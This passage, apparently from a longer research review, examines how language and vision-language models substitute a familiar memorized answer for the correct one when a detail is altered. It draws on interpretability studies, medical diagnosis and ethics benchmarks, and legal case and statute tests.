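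Pandere and colleagues found that largely the same heads mattered before and after chat training. They point out that in four of their five methods, they only observed the network or supported those observations. In the fifth, they changed the network by suppressing the five heads that most favored the prompt, and the base models followed the one-sentence statements 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Suppressing five random heads in the later layers had almost no effect, so the drop depended on which heads they suppressed.

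The labels "memory head" and "context head" are approximate. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that the same part of a network can contribute to both roles, which limits what researchers can achieve by changing a single head.

Overshadowing, in which a famous fact displaces an obscure one, is more like a conflict between two memorized facts than one between memory and input. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked for attention heads that settle conflicts between memorized facts in general, but changing the best candidates had only a modest effect. It concludes that separate circuits probably retrieve the two facts, with the answer coming from whichever circuit the prompt activates more strongly. That explanation would fit overshadowing.

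### When a familiar name switches off caution

A model could avoid many wrong answers by declining to answer when it lacks the fact it needs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B register whether a name is familiar.

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions *features*, and many are active mainly for one kind of content. The team counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They found one feature active almost only on known names and another active almost only on unknown ones.

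One feature was active on the famous titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while another was active on the altered versions "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A network can therefore register that a famous title has changed, though a few examples don't show how reliably. This would help little with the surgeon riddle, because its altered version contains no unfamiliar name.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features' strength. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could even make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Preventing the model from using this feature made refusals much rarer. Later attention heads retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and the feature reduced this attention. The effects on refusals were weaker in the two larger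 models.

The AI company Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million features in place of its MLP neurons. They used the copy to trace how features influence one another, then tested the resulting explanations on the real model.

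A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something. If the model recognizes the name in the question, "known answer" features suppress this group. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

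A model can recognize a name without having learned the requested fact. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some features for known names and answers were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

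This is causal evidence for why the model answered at all, but it doesn't explain why it chose that paper. The answer would have been correct if the question had named one of the paper's actual authors, so the error resembles exemplar substitution. Lindsey and colleagues, however, describe it as a plausible guess. It is also possible that the model had stored a correct answer but failed to recall it.

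The explanation is incomplete in other ways. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had an effect only when they were very strong. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successful ones.

### Where a picture overrides memory

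*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on pictures made to show familiar objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, or at the wrong relative size, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry. The question that came with the blue strawberry was either "What color is this strawberry?" (correct answer "blue") or "What color are most strawberries?" (correct answer "red").

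The table gives accuracy on the altered color pictures. The last two columns show how often the researchers could switch an answer by changing the model's activations:

| Model | "This" correct (%) | "Most" correct (%) | Switched from remembered to visible color (%) | Switched from visible to remembered color (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 81.7 | 37.9 | 89.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.7 | 47.5 | 93.6 | 56.8 |
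| Janus-Pro | 82.6 | 43.3 | 94.0 | 46.3 |

The models were much better at reporting an unusual color than other models were at counting an extra leg, probably because a color that covers the whole object is hard to miss. Their main problem was the opposite of exemplar substitution. When asked what color most strawberries are, they often gave the color in the picture.

Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of each answer across the layers. When they asked LLaVA-Next about most strawberries, the remembered color gained probability in the middle and late layers, but the visible color overtook it near the end. When they asked about "this" strawberry, the visible color was clearly more probable by the middle layers.

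The paper describes a general shift from memory to the image, but its figures show that the shift was far from universal. On the color questions about most objects, the lead changed at least once in 58% of cases for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and only 11% for Janus-Pro.

To switch the answers, they computed the average difference between the model's activations for "this" and "most" questions and added it to the last token's vector in selected layers, a technique known as *steering*. Switching from the remembered to the visible color worked best in layers 16–19 of LLaVA-Next, 18–21 of Qwen2-VL and 17–20 of Janus-Pro. For size, steering toward the picture switched 67–86% of answers, and steering toward memory switched 28–52%.

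These interventions show that activations in those layers affect the choice between memory and image. But the steering vector is the difference between the activations for two questions, so adding it may simply make the model answer the other question. That would be less useful when a model is already asked the right question and still says that a five-legged dog has four legs. Steering toward the image also increased attention to the picture. This is consistent with the finding by Alzahrani and colleagues that raising attention to the parts a model had to count improved its performance.

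*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found the same weakness in five vision-language models. The models answered 86–96% of questions correctly when image and memory did not conflict, but only 18–56% when the question asked for the usual attribute and the image showed a different one. When the researchers copied activations from one run of a model into another, visual information took effect in earlier layers and more strongly than remembered information.

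This seems to contradict the order that Golovanevsky and colleagues describe. Copying activations gives better evidence of what affects the answer, since the logit lens only reads the network. But both results could be right, because information can influence the final answer before the logit lens can convert it into a word.

### Recognizing a picture too late

The opposite can happen when a text supplies the false fact and a picture only identifies the subject. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked about that subject by name or with a picture. They included only facts that the model could recall when nothing contradicted them.

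Qwen2.5-VL-7B ignored the false statement and gave the memorized artist in 4% of cases when it was given an artwork's name, compared with 52% when it was given a picture of the artwork. The difference was smaller in the 72-billion-parameter version, at 15% and 24%, and Gemma-3-27B relied slightly more on memory when it was given the name. For some other facts, such as celebrities' birth years, most models showed little or no difference.

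The researchers looked for the cause in the smaller model, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from each of the three families they tested. When they stopped the tokens of a name from attending to the false statement, the answers shifted strongly toward memory. Restoring the MLPs' original output largely reversed this. So attention to the statement normally keeps the MLPs from supplying the memorized fact.

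With pictures, blocking attention made little difference, which suggests that this suppression was already weak. Paraselli and colleagues think that models need more layers to recognize a subject in a picture than to recognize its name, so the suppression comes too late. Their interventions support the role of attention and the MLPs, but they partly inferred the explanation about timing from earlier research. The pictures were unaltered, so it is unclear whether a similar delay contributes to errors on pictures of five-legged dogs.

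### From facts to problems

Recalling a capital takes one step, but solving an altered puzzle may require a model to abandon a whole remembered solution. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) compared average activations on reasoning questions with those on recall questions. It proposes that the difference, a single direction, controls whether a model reasons or recalls. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that such a direction can separate the two kinds of question, but examines whether further training changes it.

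*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines memorized problems more directly, by identifying neurons associated with memorization and changing their strength while a model works on benchmark problems. In the most sensitive layer, strengthening these neurons raised accuracy on problems that had leaked into the training data by 4.4%, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8%. Neither change had a consistent effect on problems that had not leaked. This is causal evidence that the neurons help the model recall leaked answers, although the effect is small. If the same neurons contribute to exemplar substitution, weakening them should make the model give the canonical answer less often on altered versions of the leaked problems.

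## Does this happen in medical diagnosis and medical ethics?

This happens in both fields, at least on tests that researchers designed to provoke it. How often it happens with real patients is much less clear, because the main studies used invented patients and exam questions.

In medicine, the familiar example is usually a pattern rather than a single text. Textbooks and exams so often link anticoagulants (drugs that keep blood from clotting) with bleeding in the brain that one brings the other to mind. Thinking of the familiar diagnosis first is usually good medicine, but it becomes an error when something about the patient rules that diagnosis out or makes another more likely.

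The diagnosis written about most isn't always the most common among patients. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates this with a young woman who has a movable lump in her breast. A model that answers "breast cancer" picks a diagnosis people often write about, but at her age a fibroadenoma, a benign growth, is far more common.

### A patient without a brain

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke the Einstellung effect. In one question, a patient who takes an anticoagulant is lethargic. The familiar response is a CT scan of the head to look for a bleed, but this patient has no brain, so there can be no bleed. The right choice is to ask for more information, since the lethargy may not be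 new. GPT-4o's answer instead cited an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as evidence of a possible bleed, even though nobody without a brain could have a normal EEG.

The logic of the question takes three lines:

anticoagulant → suspect a brain bleed (a rule of thumb)

brain bleed → the patient has a brain (always true)

no brain → no brain bleed (follows from the second line)

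A rule of thumb has exceptions, so it has to give way when it conflicts with something that is always true.

Other questions leave out information that a doctor would need before acting, and 53 of the 100 include the option of seeking more information. Some give a test result close to the usual threshold for treatment and a reason that threshold doesn't apply to the patient. In another question, the blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 suggested repeating the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists.

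Five physicians averaged 66% on Kim and colleagues' questions. The best models available at the end of 2024 did significantly worse, with 52% for DeepSeek-R1, 50% for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 48% for o1. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the low scores, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate.

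However, mARC-QA is not a paired test. For example, it has no matching question in which the patient on the anticoagulant does have a brain. Nobody can therefore calculate a trap rate from it, and a wrong answer may be unrelated to the familiar one. Physicians checked the questions' content, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect.

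Some official answers may also be debatable. On 20 of the questions, most of the five physicians missed the official answer. Kim and colleagues argue that if these questions were flawed, the models would waver between answers from one run to the next. Over 15 runs, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight. But a capable model would also be consistently "wrong" if the official answer was mistaken, so consistency can't rule out bad questions. There is better evidence that the questions are sound, because the researchers inspected the eight that both DeepSeek-R1 and most of the physicians missed and found no systematic flaws.

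### The same test a year later

The same six researchers and a new colleague repeated the test with newer reasoning models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). They set each model to its highest level of effort. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, nine points above the physicians' average, but its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning did not differ significantly from the physicians'. GPT-5.1 avoided o1's mistake about the forehead. It recognized that the reading was unreliable and treated the patient according to their condition.

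A rise from about 50% to 75% is large, but the comparison with physicians is weak. The retest apparently reuses the scores of the original five physicians. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard deviation of those scores as 13 points. With five people, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average physician's score runs from about 50% to 82%, and many quite different models would score within that range.

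Prem and colleagues had the same difficulty in their own test. On 90 new exam-style questions, physicians got 85.6% right. A group of six models got 94.4%, with a question counted as right if at least three of the models answered it correctly. The difference of almost nine points was not statistically significant, because a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 14 or 15 points. The researchers rightly warn that a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two groups are equally good.

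The published interval for Claude's score on mARC-QA, 73.8% to 76.3%, is also misleadingly narrow, because it reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same 100 questions. As an estimate of how Claude would score on other questions of this kind, the result has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points in each direction.

Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed. Claude 4.1 Opus consistently answered 11 of them correctly, and the researchers suggest that strong models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people. But the physicians scored only 36% on this set partly because it was made up of questions most of them had missed, which biases the comparison in Claude's favor.

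Newer models may also have trained on the questions, because Kim and colleagues put them online. A study of other public medical questions suggests how much this might matter. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models did this for about a quarter of the questions. When shown the full question, the 12 models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the others.

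Some of that advantage may arise because questions that are easier to answer are also easier to guess from their options. An effect this size wouldn't explain the whole improvement on mARC-QA, but familiarity could matter more there because a model is unlikely to guess the test's surprising answers from general medical knowledge. Running the same reconstruction test on mARC-QA would help settle this.

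The improvement also doesn't extend to every model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models, many of them small, which averaged 36.8% on mARC-QA.

### Two patients who differ in one detail

MedEinst, which Chen and colleagues built to measure the trap rate, contains 5,383 pairs of original and altered cases covering 49 diseases. It is based on DDXPlus, a large set of computer-generated patients. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He smokes, and someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the original case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.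 A model without special help diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

The table shows results for some of the models. The last three columns cover only the pairs in which the model solved the original case. The columns for correct and other diagnoses are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Original solved (%) | Altered case: correct (%) | Altered case: old diagnosis, or trap rate (%) | Altered case: other diagnosis (%) |
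|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 29.1 | 51.9 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 20.5 | 60.9 | 18.6 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0 | 15.9 | 66.1 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 26.8 | 46.1 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 43.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 29.5 | 43.5 | 27.1 |

When they had solved the original case, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got about 29% of the altered versions right. GPT-5 has a much higher trap rate because it more often repeated the original diagnosis. Claude more often gave a different wrong diagnosis, which would not be much better for a patient with an embolism.

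Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the diagnostic errors of three models, including its own, and experts checked a sample. In about 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive new detail. In the other 65% or so, it mentioned the detail but either didn't analyze it enough (43%) or explained it away (22%).

### Do stronger models have stronger priors?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more of the original cases than the other models did, but both had trap rates above 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that better models learn the usual patterns so well that they overlook contrary evidence, an effect the researchers call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness".

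Chen and colleagues' results give this little support. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model of moderate size, has the highest trap rate. In the Qwen3 family, the trap rate falls from 54% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at both 32 billion and 235 billion. Across all 15 models they tested without an agent system, the correlation between accuracy on the original cases and trap rate is about 0.5. It drops to about 0.3 without the two weakest models, which solved fewer than 15% of the originals. They report no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness.

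It is also doubtful that MedEinst's original cases are familiar in the relevant sense. GPT-5 solved only 54% of them, whereas *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that it scored 96% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The way the cases were selected probably explains much of this gap. DDXPlus lists possible diagnoses for each patient with their probabilities, and Chen and colleagues kept only patients whose correct diagnosis and leading alternative differed in probability by less than half a percentage point, because they wanted cases that probability alone could not decide. They also define an original as a typical case in which the model's prior favors the correct diagnosis, but a patient with two almost equally likely diagnoses is hardly a typical case of either.

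This makes the trap rate harder to interpret, because a model can have a high trap rate without recalling a famous case. A model that can't tell the two diseases apart and guesses at random would solve about 50% of the originals and have a trap rate of 50%, which is close to GPT-5's results. It would get both cases right in 25% of pairs, compared with 16% for GPT-5. A model that ignored the changed detail and always gave the same answer to the same text would repeat its answer whenever it solved the original, for a trap rate of up to 100%.

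Reversing the test would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could take the altered cases that a model diagnosed correctly and count how often it gives the same diagnosis for the originals. If it makes this mistake as often as the reverse one, it is probably poor at telling the diseases apart. If its mistakes mainly favor the more familiar disease, that familiarity is influencing its answers. MedEinst provides some evidence of this influence, since trap rates were high for pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of common conditions such as flu and anxiety.

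The correct answers are also less certain than in an altered riddle. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges when building the collection, and kept a pair only if at least two of them agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. The researchers then tested the same three models. The selection should have helped these models, because it removed cases where most of them disagreed with the intended answer, so their poor results are striking. Perhaps they can recognize the right diagnosis when someone proposes it but don't reach it alone, much as models can fail to recall facts they have stored. They may also have been too ready to approve a diagnosis that the researchers suggested.

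Physicians who reviewed the sample of 1,500 pairs approved 96% of them. But they judged whether the pairs were sound, which is easier than making the diagnosis without knowing the intended answer. MedEinst reports no physician score, so we don't know whether doctors would have a trap rate below 52%.

### An agent that checks the evidence

Chen and colleagues also built ECR-Agent, a system that runs the model Qwen3-32B through a fixed series of steps. The model first lists five possible diagnoses. Separately, it writes down the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis, marking each as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical databases for evidence that distinguishes the five diseases, and checks whether the patient has the findings that each disease should produce. Each diagnosis d gets the score

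S(d) = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × expected findings that are missing

where the three weights set how much each kind of evidence counts. Finally, the model chooses a diagnosis using its first impression, these scores and similar cases from a stored collection.

ECR-Agent solved 69.5% of the original cases, compared with 40.3% for Qwen3-32B alone, and its trap rate was 33.8% instead of 43.5%. Accuracy on the altered cases improved less. When Qwen3-32B alone had solved the original, it got 29.5% of the altered cases right, and ECR-Agent got 34.8%. So only about half of the drop in the trap rate came from correct diagnoses, and the rest came from different wrong diagnoses.

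The comparison with the other models is also uneven. Before the test, ECR-Agent worked through 853 training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, while the other models had no practice. Without this practice, ECR-Agent solved 55.5% of the originals and had a trap rate of 38.3%. Practice raised its score on the originals by 14 percentage points. But among the cases whose original it solved, the share of altered versions it got right barely changed, from 36% without practice to 35% with it. It may mostly have learned how DDXPlus describes its diseases.

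ECR-Agent correctly switched the 22-year-old's diagnosis to pulmonary embolism, but its reasoning had other flaws. It treated the earlier blood clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, when a previous clot only makes an embolism more likely. It also counted the lack of a scan against a collapsed lung, although a doctor would normally want a scan to confirm an embolism too. Its evidence therefore supports the right answer less firmly than its report suggests.

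### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, left the patients unchanged and altered the answer options. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them, and six models answered both versions:

| Model | Original (%) | Right answer replaced (%) | Drop (points) |
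|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

(The article's text assigns three of the drops to the wrong models, but the figures in its table are consistent.)

Bedi and colleagues reason that the medical problem is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons through it should do equally well on both. They take the drop as a sign of pattern matching. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, dropped the least. The test included no later reasoning models, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, as The Decoder notes in *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

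One objection is that this format is harder in itself, for people as well as models. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct. That drop of about 20 points is larger than the drop for either of the two reasoning models here. A test-taker has to reject every other option to choose "none", and it is tempting to settle for the one that seems least wrong.

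Tam and colleagues found the same difficulty in 28 models on a general knowledge test. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 91% to 66% when "none of the above" was the right answer. Adding it as a wrong option hardly changed the models' scores, so its presence alone didn't cause the drop. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and then find that it isn't listed.

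Additional training on such questions also raised the rate at which the small model Llama 3 8B correctly chose "none of the above" from 29% to 58%. But when another answer was right, its accuracy fell from 64% to 55%, so it had partly learned to choose "none" more often. Some of the drop that Bedi and colleagues measured may therefore come from test-taking habits.

Average accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 50.9%, when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all the answer options and had 12 models answer medical questions in their own words. They didn't change any details about the patients either, and there was no familiar wrong answer for the models to choose. Good scores on multiple-choice exams evidently depend heavily on seeing the right answer in the list.

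Exemplar substitution doesn't cause the drop, because the memorized answer is no longer among the options for the model to choose. Remembering that answer should even help, since its absence from the list is a good reason to choose "none". The results of Bedi and colleagues show that exam scores are fragile, but not that models mistake one patient for another.

### The parents who had already agreed

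Medical ethics offers a clearer case. In 2025, Shelly Soffer and three colleagues tested several commercial models on altered versions of riddles and well-known ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a child needs a blood transfusion to survive, but the parents refuse it on religious grounds. The usual recommendation is to override the refusal. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal, according to an announcement by Mount Sinai, the New York health system whose medical school led the study.

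This is exemplar substitution with practical consequences. The right answer is beyond dispute because the parents never refused, so doctors have nothing to override. The child would receive the transfusion either way, so the medical outcome might be the same. But a hospital that followed the advice could start a needless legal dispute with parents who had agreed to everything.

The researchers also gave the models a version of the surgeon riddle that explicitly identifies the boy's father as the surgeon, and some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. The announcement refers only to "some" and "many" models, so these examples show that the error occurs in medical ethics but not how common it is. They also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

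### Can both January 2026 studies be right?

The mARC-QA retest and MedEinst both appeared in January 2026 and seem to contradict each other. In the retest, strong reasoning models avoided most of the traps and did about as well as physicians. In MedEinst, leading models fell for about half of its traps. Differences between the models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in the retest but had one of the highest trap rates in MedEinst.

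The difference between the tasks probably matters more. In mARC-QA's best-known question, one fact makes the familiar diagnosis impossible, and the right response is among the options. A model that reasons at length has a good chance of noticing the contradiction. In MedEinst, the changed detail only makes one disease more likely than another, and the model has to weigh it against everything else in the description. More reasoning doesn't help much if the model misjudges how strong the evidence is. The retest also used the highest reasoning settings, while Chen and colleagues used an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

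The two studies also measure different things. MedEinst counts repeated diagnoses, while mARC-QA compares models with physicians on overall accuracy. MedEinst did not test physicians, who might do just as badly. Both results could hold if reasoning models have become good at rejecting impossible diagnoses but are still poor at choosing between two plausible ones. Researchers could check this by giving models MedEinst's cases as multiple-choice questions and mARC-QA's questions without options.

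### What real patients would add

Kim and colleagues say doctors are unlikely to meet the patients in mARC-QA. MedEinst's patients are more ordinary, but a computer generated them and a language model edited them. Later scans, tissue samples or the course of the illness can often confirm a real patient's diagnosis, so researchers needn't rely on another model's opinion. They could look for patients who turned out to have an embolism although their first symptoms suggested a collapsed lung, and match them with similar patients who did have a collapsed lung. They could then give models and doctors the notes from each patient's first examination. Recent records that no model had trained on would be best.

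Testing models on real patients would also show how many false alarms they raise when they avoid the error. Suppose that 1,000 people have the same complaints, and that 980 have a common illness and 20 have a rare, dangerous one. A model that always names the common illness is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 dangerous cases. Another model finds 15 of the 20 but also wrongly suspects the rare illness in 49 of the other patients. It is right only 94.6% of the time, yet many doctors would prefer it. On a test with equal numbers of each illness, the first model would score 50% and the second 85%, and the false alarms would barely affect the second model's score.

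In a real clinic, the doctor can also order tests and change the diagnosis as results arrive. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested models this way, giving them information in rounds. In one case, a model first diagnosed an infection and kept that diagnosis through all three rounds. It never identified the patient's main blood disorder, a relapse of myelodysplastic syndrome (a bone marrow disease), even though genetic results were available by the end. Psychologists call sticking to a first judgment anchoring. The first diagnosis needn't come from a famous case, but a familiar one could do lasting harm if the model fails to revise it.

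## Does this happen with legal cases and statutes?

It probably does, but there is less evidence than in medicine. Studies have found that models do poorly on questions about obscure court cases and sometimes apply outdated law. Almost no studies seem to have tested whether a model, given a case that differs from a landmark case in one decisive fact, answers as if it were the landmark case.

Law is a hard test because resemblance to an earlier case is often a good reason to give the same answer. A *precedent* is an earlier decision in a relevantly similar case. Some precedents bind other courts; *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that a decision of the UK Supreme Court can bind the High Court, but not the reverse. A lawyer who wants a different result has to *distinguish* the precedent, which means pointing to a difference between the cases that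 justifies a different answer.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines two kinds of difference that make a precedent a weaker guide to a new case. Either the precedent contains a fact that favored the winner and is missing from the new case, or the new case contains a fact that favors the side that lost the precedent. In the paper's example, the defendant won the precedent, and in both cases nobody had taken security measures to protect the disputed information. But in the new case the defendant knew the information was confidential, which favors the plaintiff.

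Any two cases differ in names, dates and places, which usually don't matter. A lawyer can make a mistake by following a famous case too closely or by dismissing it over a trivial difference.

### An altered Miranda case

In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use Ernesto Miranda's confession. Police had arrested him and questioned him without telling him that he could remain silent and have a lawyer present.

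Suppose a prompt retells this story with one change: nobody arrests the man. He drives himself to the police station, and the detectives tell him he can leave whenever he likes. They question him without giving the warnings, he confesses, and he goes home. The prompt then asks whether *Miranda* keeps the confession out of court. The canonical answer is yes, but the correct answer is no, because police only have to give the warnings before questioning someone in custody.

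| Version | In custody | Questioned without warnings | *Miranda* excludes the confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes |
| Different crime and city | yes | yes | yes |
| Free to leave | no | yes | no |
| Confesses before any questions | yes | no | no |

A correct answer must take into account that the man was free to leave and that being inside a police station does not by itself put him in custody. It should not say that the confession is certainly admissible, since a court could still exclude it under a different rule if the police had forced it out of him. The version with a different crime and city is a control, which a model would get wrong if it treated every change as decisive.

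### What models know about court cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on real US federal cases, 5,000 each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. On questions with checkable answers, such as who wrote the majority opinion, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. When asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed, all four models did little or no better than guessing.

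The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts. Part of that difference comes from a question that asked which court had decided a case but included a citation revealing the level of the court. That left one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts. GPT-4's error rates on that question were 0%, 49% and 83%. The gap was smaller on the question about authors, with error rates of 80%, 96% and 92%.

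Fame also mattered among Supreme Court cases. Dahl and colleagues measured a case's prominence by its position in the network of citations between cases. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply among roughly the most prominent tenth of cases. However, the models did worst on cases from the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential court of appeals.

These results show that the models recall obscure cases poorly, not that they answer with famous ones instead. The closest thing to exemplar substitution was that the models named a few justices as authors much more often than those justices had written opinions. Llama 2 favored Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 favored John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. But a model that can't recall who wrote an opinion may name a justice who appears often in its training data.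 To show substitution, researchers would have to find that the justice it named had written a better-known opinion in a similar case.

Later models still make mistakes of this kind. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) had a law graduate check the laws and precedents that models mentioned in essays. When OpenAI's o3 had no examples or legal texts, 35% of its mentions were false, compared with 23% when it had both. Overall, 67% of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with 15% of the mentions of laws. Many of these errors may be inventions rather than confusions with a famous case.

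Some correct answers don't seem to depend on memory of the case. In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025), models read a passage from a court opinion and chose the matching holding, the legal principle that a cited case stands for. When the researchers replaced the real citations with invented ones, 88% of the answers stayed the same. This is only modest evidence against memorization, because about 90% of each passage was unchanged and could still have triggered recall. The correct answer also stayed the same, so the test can't show what a model does when its memory conflicts with the text.

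### Real and invented statutes

Statutes are easier to test because a researcher can put the whole rule in the prompt. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested GPT-3 on 100 two-choice questions about nine sections of the US tax code. GPT-3 got 71% right in the best setup, which included the text of the law. Without the text or any worked examples, it got 38–49% right, no better than guessing.

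GPT-3's reasoning showed imperfect recall of the law. When asked about section 152(d)(2)(A), which covers a taxpayer's children and their descendants, the model gave a rule about brothers and sisters. That rule is in the next subparagraph, and GPT-3 also got its wording wrong.

The researchers then asked it to recite 530 sections from across the US Code. It never reproduced one exactly, and only eight of its answers were closer to the requested section than to any other in the same title (the Code's main division). It often gave the gist of a different section. That looks like substitution, but the researchers did not test whether the section it gave was better known than the one they requested.

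Researchers tested GPT-3 on statutes written with nonsense words, so that it couldn't answer from memory. In one of them, a "rolang" is any soultratessly or any parkinse. Section 1001(b) defines a soultratessly as any oxideney or chastiles, and section 1001(c) defines a parkinse as any portle or frestes. GPT-3 was told that Alexis is a portle and asked whether section 1001(b) applies to her. The correct answer is no, because portles come under section 1001(c), but GPT-3 answered yes.

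GPT-3 correctly answered 78% of yes-or-no questions about the simplest statutes of this kind. That is only 56% after correcting for chance, since guessing would get half of them right. In about 97% of its errors with nonsense words, it wrongly said that a provision applied. With two worked examples in the prompt, it correctly answered all the questions about the simplest statutes but only 81% of those about the most complex ones.

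GPT-3 is far behind current models, so these scores are of historical interest, but invented statutes are still a useful check for missing skill.

### When the law changes

Amendments to statutes create altered cases naturally, because the same facts can have opposite answers on different dates. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions about German law based on such amendments, which a language model drafted and experts validated. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on January 1, 2025. A model that finished training before the amendment may give the old answer simply because it never learned the new rule.

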